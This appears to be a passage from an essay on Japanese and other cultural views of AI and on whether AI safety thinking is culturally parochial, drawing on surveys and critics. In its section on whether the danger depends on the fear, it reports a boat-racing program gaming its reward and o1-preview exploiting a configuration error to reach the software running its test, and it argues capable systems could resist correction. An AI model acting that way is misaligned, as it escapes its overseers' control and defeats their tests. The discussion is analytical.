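The history of AI in Japan could seem to challenge that assumption, although White and Katsuno do not use it that way. If intelligence needs a feeling body, a program in a data centre can never be truly intelligent, and perhaps never very dangerous either. Recent results in mathematics are strong evidence against this. Language models have no bodies, yet in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Models have since solved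 open research problems. They learned from text by people who do have bodies, which helps explain where their ability came from but doesn't limit what they can now do.

White and Katsuno make a more modest claim, which the mathematics does not contradict. Which abilities people call intelligence, and which they try to build first, can be a cultural choice even if a machine without a body is very good at some of them. For safety, though, the ability matters more than the name. A system that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Separating reasoning from motivation is not foreign to Japan either, since Nagao's scheme also puts them in different compartments.

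The choice of concept affects what people watch for. Qoobo would score close to zero on any scale of ability to reach goals, yet Kaori turned to it when she was upset. A safety test that measured only reasoning would miss this kind of influence, and could miss it in a much more capable system too. *Emotional AI, Ethics, and Japanese Spice* argues that AI ethics is too focused on the individual and could learn from modern Japanese philosophers, who knew Western philosophy well. It would be useful to examine how a machine changes relationships, as well as testing what it can do alone.

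### Coexistence and control

AI risk discourse also tends to assume that people will either control capable machines or come into conflict with them. Noema's *Uncanny Valets* connects the fear of intelligent machines with the belief that only humans have a soul or free will. On this view, a machine that seems to act intelligently threatens humanity's unique status. The essay contrasts this with Shinto, Daoism and Buddhism, in which animals, places and perhaps machines can have a spirit.

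This may explain why some people find clever machines disturbing, but the worry about losing control doesn't depend on human uniqueness. Anyone who shares a world with something that is more capable than they are and has different aims has reason to worry. Believing that it has a spirit would not remove that reason, and people who believe in spirits often fear some of them.

LOVOT is also a poor example of life without control. It is small enough to pick up, and its wheels fold away when someone does. Groove X sells it for about $2,700, charges at least $80 a month, repairs it and updates its software. When White asked Aya about moving an old LOVOT's data into a new body, she was excited by the idea of a companion that never died, but the companion would survive only as long as someone kept the data. Owners rarely need to give orders because the company has already decided most of what the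 robot can do. Sony could leave obedience out of AIBO's rules for much the same reason, since a robot dog that refuses to shake hands does no harm.

Katsuno and White borrow the idea of "companion species" from the theorist Donna Haraway, who argues that humans and other beings depend on and change each other in unequal ways. Dogs have fared fairly well living with people and chickens much worse, but people set the terms for both. An AI system more capable than people could set the terms instead. The outcome for people would then depend largely on its goals, and an owner's happy years with LOVOT are almost no evidence of what those goals would be.

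Inatani's experimental approach has a similar limit. It suits robots in cafés, because a shopkeeper who regrets the blue sticker can peel it off. It would be reckless with a system that could resist correction, because society might not get a second try. The Moonshot goal describes living side by side with robots that keep learning and becoming more intelligent, but its wording leaves out how people would correct one that had learned something harmful. People would need some form of control first, and coexistence might then be a reasonable description of its purpose.

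Inatani's question about what kind of society people want is still worth asking before such systems arrive. White's worry about who loses out when society welcomes robots would apply more strongly to these systems, since a machine that could do most people's work could displace many more people than a care robot that needs staff to operate it.

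## Is AI safety culturally parochial?

Several critics accuse AI risk discourse of cultural parochialism, or something close to it: taking the assumptions of one culture for universal ones. As an argument, the charge runs like this:

1. The main accounts of AI risk come from a small, mostly English-speaking group.
2. Their assumptions reflect that group's own stories and philosophy.
3. Assumptions that other cultures do not share should not set priorities for the world.

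Calling AI safety parochial can be a complaint about where its ideas came from, whether they are true, which harms get attention, or who decides how AI should behave. Evidence for one complaint may not support another. For example, a count of who works in AI safety could show that the field is narrow without showing that its ideas are wrong.

The last step is also too strong. A community can reasonably refuse to live by someone else's values, but disbelieving in a physical danger doesn't protect anyone from it. Many nineteenth-century doctors did not believe that germs cause disease, for example, and their patients still caught cholera. The charge therefore depends on how far the accounts of AI risk rest on values and how far they rest on claims about what machines will do.

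### Where the ideas came from

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who ran much of Global AI Narratives, are mainly concerned with whose visions of AI dominate. According to the publisher's description of *Imagining AI*, Hollywood dominates perceptions of AI in the English-speaking West and beyond, and a "disproportionately white, male, US-based elite" shapes much of the technology. In an abstract for a talk on the book, Dihal more bluntly calls AI in the West "a product of the white male imagination". Dihal complained in Digital Earth's *Break the Digital Monoculture* that in British and American discussion "it's always the Terminator or Asimov's laws".

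Cave and Dihal sort these stories into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live forever but fear ceasing to be human, and they hope for a life of ease but fear becoming useless. They want machines that satisfy every desire but fear losing interest in each other. They also want the power that machines could give them but fear that the machines will dominate them. Much of the worry about losing control of AI resembles that last fear.

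*The Terminator* is now known almost everywhere, but stories about armed or watchful machines are much older than Hollywood, and some come from outside the West. Dihal mentions Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth who threw boulders at pirates, and an Indian story in which silver robots guard the Buddha's remains.

Some people who take AI risk seriously accept the complaint about the field's cultural origins. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which warns governments against waiting for proof of harm, also describes AI research as fairly uniform culturally and dominated by English-speaking white and Asian men. It cites researchers who expect such a community to neglect problems in India and other non-Western places.

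This is a good reason to think the field's list of dangers is incomplete, but not to remove anything from it. A uniform group could also exaggerate a danger it knows from films. It would then need outsiders to check its reasoning, who would have to examine the arguments as well as the people making them.

### Joi Ito on Western fear

Joi Ito, a Japanese technologist who then directed the MIT Media Lab, went further in 2018. In the lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, he attributes the fear to religion and slavery. In Shinto, rocks, tools and homes have spirits, so humans are not special. Monotheists, in Ito's account, see humans as special, and their belief that humans may own everything else helped to produce slavery on a large scale. Slave owners then feared that the people they oppressed would overthrow them. Ito wonders whether this fear is "almost uniquely Judeo-Christian"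 and now feeds the fear of robots.

Though Ito does not argue that powerful machines are safe, he would rather people thought of an "Extended Intelligence" integrated with humans than of an artificial intelligence that threatens them. This suggests he thinks the threat owes a good deal to Western framing. Anyone who takes that view is questioning whether the accounts of AI risk are true, as well as where they came from.

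The religious half of the theory is weak. Ito heard it in the late 1980s from a professor whose name he could not remember. The professor's example was the Luddites, who supposedly smashed looms because Westerners dislike the idea of spirits in things. Ito mentions that the looms were eliminating their jobs, which seems enough to explain why they smashed them. He also calls Shinto Japan's official national religion, though the postwar constitution separates religion from the state. Dihal calls the appeal to spirits a "shortcut", and Gygi had already given reasons to doubt it in a history of factory robots.

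The half about slavery is more convincing. Karel Čapek took the word "robot" from the Czech for forced labour, and his 1920 play *R.U.R.* ends with the robots killing nearly everyone. Ito also notes that many of the people who warn about robots are racing to build them. Guilt about slavery may well explain why audiences like stories of robot revolt, but it doesn't help an engineer determine whether a particular system will follow instructions.

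### White and Katsuno against "East" and "West"

In their 2022 article, White and Katsuno object when engineers build one psychologist's model of emotion into machines and present it as universal. They want developers to allow for other ideas of what an emotion is. This supports part of the charge that AI safety is culturally parochial, but only by inference, since they were writing about technology that handles emotion. Applying the same lesson to AI safety would mean asking which local assumptions its researchers have mistaken for facts.

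The same article weakens Ito's version. White and Katsuno compare Japan with North America and Europe to get beyond the contrast between "East" and "West", which they consider far too common in writing on robots. They draw on the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod, who argued in 1991 that the concept of culture tends to separate groups of people and rank them, and who called for "writing against culture". White and Katsuno take this to mean that scholars should keep the concept but make it more varied.

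Their own evidence includes a 1999 survey in which Harada Akira asked kansei researchers what *kansei* means, and the answers fell under five themes. If specialists in one Japanese field disagree about their central term, the whole country is unlikely to share an attitude to robots. Ito reverses the usual ranking by treating Japan's tradition as the wiser one, but he still separates Japan from the West. The organisers of the Tokyo workshop made the same separation when they set an exercise on East and West.

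Ideas about AI have also long crossed between countries. White and Katsuno note that a visit by Norbert Wiener in 1956 prompted much of the early translation of such work into Japanese. An extract from a book on China, published by Urbanomic, explains that the Chinese term for artificial intelligence came from Japan in the mid-twentieth century. The extract contrasts the English "artificial", which hints at something alien, with Chinese and Japanese terms that mean roughly "humanmade intelligence". But "artificial" comes from a Latin word for craftsmanship, so the English term once meant much the same.

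The idea of a robot-loving East is partly a Western fantasy. Schneider and Yu (2025), in *AI Imaginaries in Asia*, discuss *The Creator*, a 2023 film by a British director about a war between a West that hates AI and an Asia that lives with it. They place the film in a long tradition of American and European stories that cast Asia as the exotic "Other". People who respond to the fear of AI in Hollywood films by pointing to a serene, robot-loving Japan may be taking that image of Japan from Hollywood too.

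### What surveys show

Surveys do find cultural differences in what people want from AI. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) asked people in the United States and China to imagine one of six future systems, such as an AI that manages a home or protects wildlife. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to control the AI and to feel connected to it. They also made nine choices between a more passive AI and one with more influence, such as one with emotions or autonomy.

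| Group | Respondents | Importance of control | Importance of connection | Choices favouring more influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 127 | 4.21 | 2.61 | 24% |
| African American | 105 | 4.08 | 3.13 | 36% |
| Chinese | 116 | 3.72 | 3.81 | 68% |

The gap was smallest on the question about control, which is the closest to AI risk. Cultural group accounted for about 5% of the variation in how much people valued control, compared with 17% for connection and 33% for influence. The Chinese average for control was still well above the middle of the scale. But 52% of the Chinese respondents preferred an AI that interacts with people on its own terms, compared with 20% in each American group. An AI safety researcher would find that preference alarming if the respondents meant it to apply to very capable systems.

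They may not have meant that, since the scenarios described helpful everyday products. The samples were small. The Chinese respondents were younger and more often male than the European Americans, but the differences in their answers remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The African American results make it harder to treat "the West" as one culture. The study had no Japanese respondents, although the paper opens with a Japanese film in which a robot reads poetry to a dying woman.

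The polling company Ipsos does survey Japan, and its results do not fit Ito's view. Capstick (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, analyses Ipsos interviews with 23,685 adults in 32 countries in April and May 2024. In China, 83% thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Capstick names Japan as an exception among Asian countries, several of which showed high excitement and low nervousness about AI. Only 19% of Japanese respondents expected AI to improve health, half the global average. Concern about the privacy of personal data was strongest in Japan and Canada.

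Newer figures are more mixed, and Japanese pessimism evidently does not extend to every question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025. Worldwide, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59%, but the share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%. The report also lists Japan among the countries where more than 60% expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% in the United States expected the opposite.

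*AI Pessimism in Japan*, published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in March 2026, suggests ordinary explanations for the pessimism: a bleak economic outlook, distrust of government and business, and unfamiliarity with the technology. In one international comparison, about 19% of employees in Japan used AI at work, against 30% to 55% in the other countries. Nearly 70% of respondents to a 2023 Japanese poll wanted regulation of AI development. These are correlations, and pessimism could cause low use as well as result from it.

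The surveys are strong evidence against treating affection for robots as a national attitude to AI, but they don't prove that Ito is wrong about robots. Someone can adore a LOVOT and still distrust a company that wants their medical records, and low expectations of AI are different from fear of it.

### Does the danger depend on the fear?

AI safety researchers can reply that the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of the evidence. But origins matter more when evidence is scarce. Forecasts about machines nobody has built depend on judgement, and people who grew up on the same films may make the same mistakes.

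One of the main arguments for AI risk does not depend on the films. Engineers train a system to score well on a target they can measure, which usually differs a little from what they want. A more capable system will find more ways to hit the target without doing what they want. Most goals are also easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a very capable system could have a reason to resist correction whatever its goal.

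The earlier steps are easy to demonstrate. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The boat's behaviour is the same whatever the observer's culture. Wiener warned about machines with badly chosen purposes in 1960, four years after he visited Japan, so even the warning came from someone whom Japanese engineers read.

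The further claim that an AI would resist correction is more speculative, but a language model has also reached its goal in a way nobody planned. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a cybersecurity test in which o1-preview had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network and found that a configuration error gave it access to the software running the test. It then used that software to start a new copy of the program that printed the text.

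This case shows that a capable model can pursue a task in ways its testers did not intend. It does not show that the model wanted power or that human extinction is likely, and OpenAI considered the behaviour benign. But OpenAI also noted that the model gathered more resources when its original task proved impossible, which fits the argument. Nobody's view of robots played a part in that, so the charge of parochialism fails as an argument that AI risk is not real.

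Researchers in Asia also work on these risks. In May 2025 an international group that included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It covers how to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones and keep control of them after release. Japan's government opened an AI Safety Institute in 2024. Critics could answer that English-speaking researchers exported this agenda, much as Hollywood exported *The Terminator*, and the agreement would be stronger evidence if Asian researchers had reached it independently. Even so, it is hard to argue that only Westerners take the problem seriously.

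### Which harms come first

A risk can be real and still get too much attention. Mírian Silva, who works with Black in AI Safety & Ethics in Brazil, argues that AI safety has drawn political attention away from harms people already suffer, and that safety is impossible while anti-Blackness goes unaddressed. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva used language models to help analyse 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

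Western critics make a similar complaint. Stanley, in *What we don't talk about when we talk about AI*, argues that talk of extinction hides the energy and water AI uses and the badly paid workers in developing countries that much of it relies on. He adds that AI companies gain from both hopeful and frightening stories, because both make their own experts seem indispensable. Since Stanley directs a British organisation, this dispute about priorities can't simply be one between cultures.

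*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) seems to contradict Silva. Its review of mostly peer-reviewed research found much safety work on immediate problems with current systems, including work on making models robust against deliberate attempts to fool them. Both findings could be right, because a paper on robustness can address a present-day fault without mentioning anyone it might hurt. Engineers could then fix many faults and still miss the ones that matter most to people they have never met.

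Silva also found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. Similarly, White and Katsuno found engineers choosing the theory of emotion that was easiest to turn into numbers. Automated tests are cheap and repeatable. A test for break-ins needs little cultural knowledge, but a test for humiliation or unhealthy dependence would need much more, so it could easily come last.

The complaint about priorities therefore still holds, but it supports widening the field. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) already defines AI safety to include socioeconomic and environmental harms alongside existential ones. A wider definition will not stop work on these harms from competing for limited money and attention, but some work helps with both present and existential harms. Better ways to stop an AI agent from exceeding its instructions would protect a clinic's patient records now and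 might help with a far more capable system later.

### Who decides

The complaint about who decides is the hardest to answer. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, IBM researcher Varshney (2023) examines how companies teach language models to follow desired values. Varshney argues that a powerful company behaves like a colonial power if it treats its own Western moral philosophy as universally correct and leaves no room for others. People who build services on a closed model must then accept whatever ideas of right and wrong the company has put into it.

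Varshney draws an alternative from Hindu thought, which has no single founder or book and allows argument even about its scriptures. Its concept of *viśeṣa-dharma* refers to ideas of right and wrong that apply in particular contexts. Varshney wants more open models so that communities can adapt them. Jacaranda Health, for example, made UlizaLlama by training Meta's Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens (small pieces of text) in Kiswahili. The model answers questions about health and farming in East Africa.

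Releasing models openly creates risks for other communities. A group that can adapt a model to its own values can usually remove the safeguards too, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The risk may be small for a model that gives health advice, and the local knowledge valuable. But if a model can break into computers, people in other countries would bear much of the risk without having had a say. This is Varshney's own objection to decisions made by a few companies.

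Varshney's proposal also depends on alignment working, because a community cannot give a model its own values if nobody knows how to make a model follow any values reliably. Every community therefore shares the technical problem, but solving it would not settle whose values the model should follow or how much danger is acceptable. At present, a few companies make many of those decisions for people who never chose them. These companies also fund some of the research into other views, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists DeepMind among the funders of Global AI Narratives. That funding does not make the findings wrong, but it is much easier for a company to fund a study of what people elsewhere think than to give them a veto.
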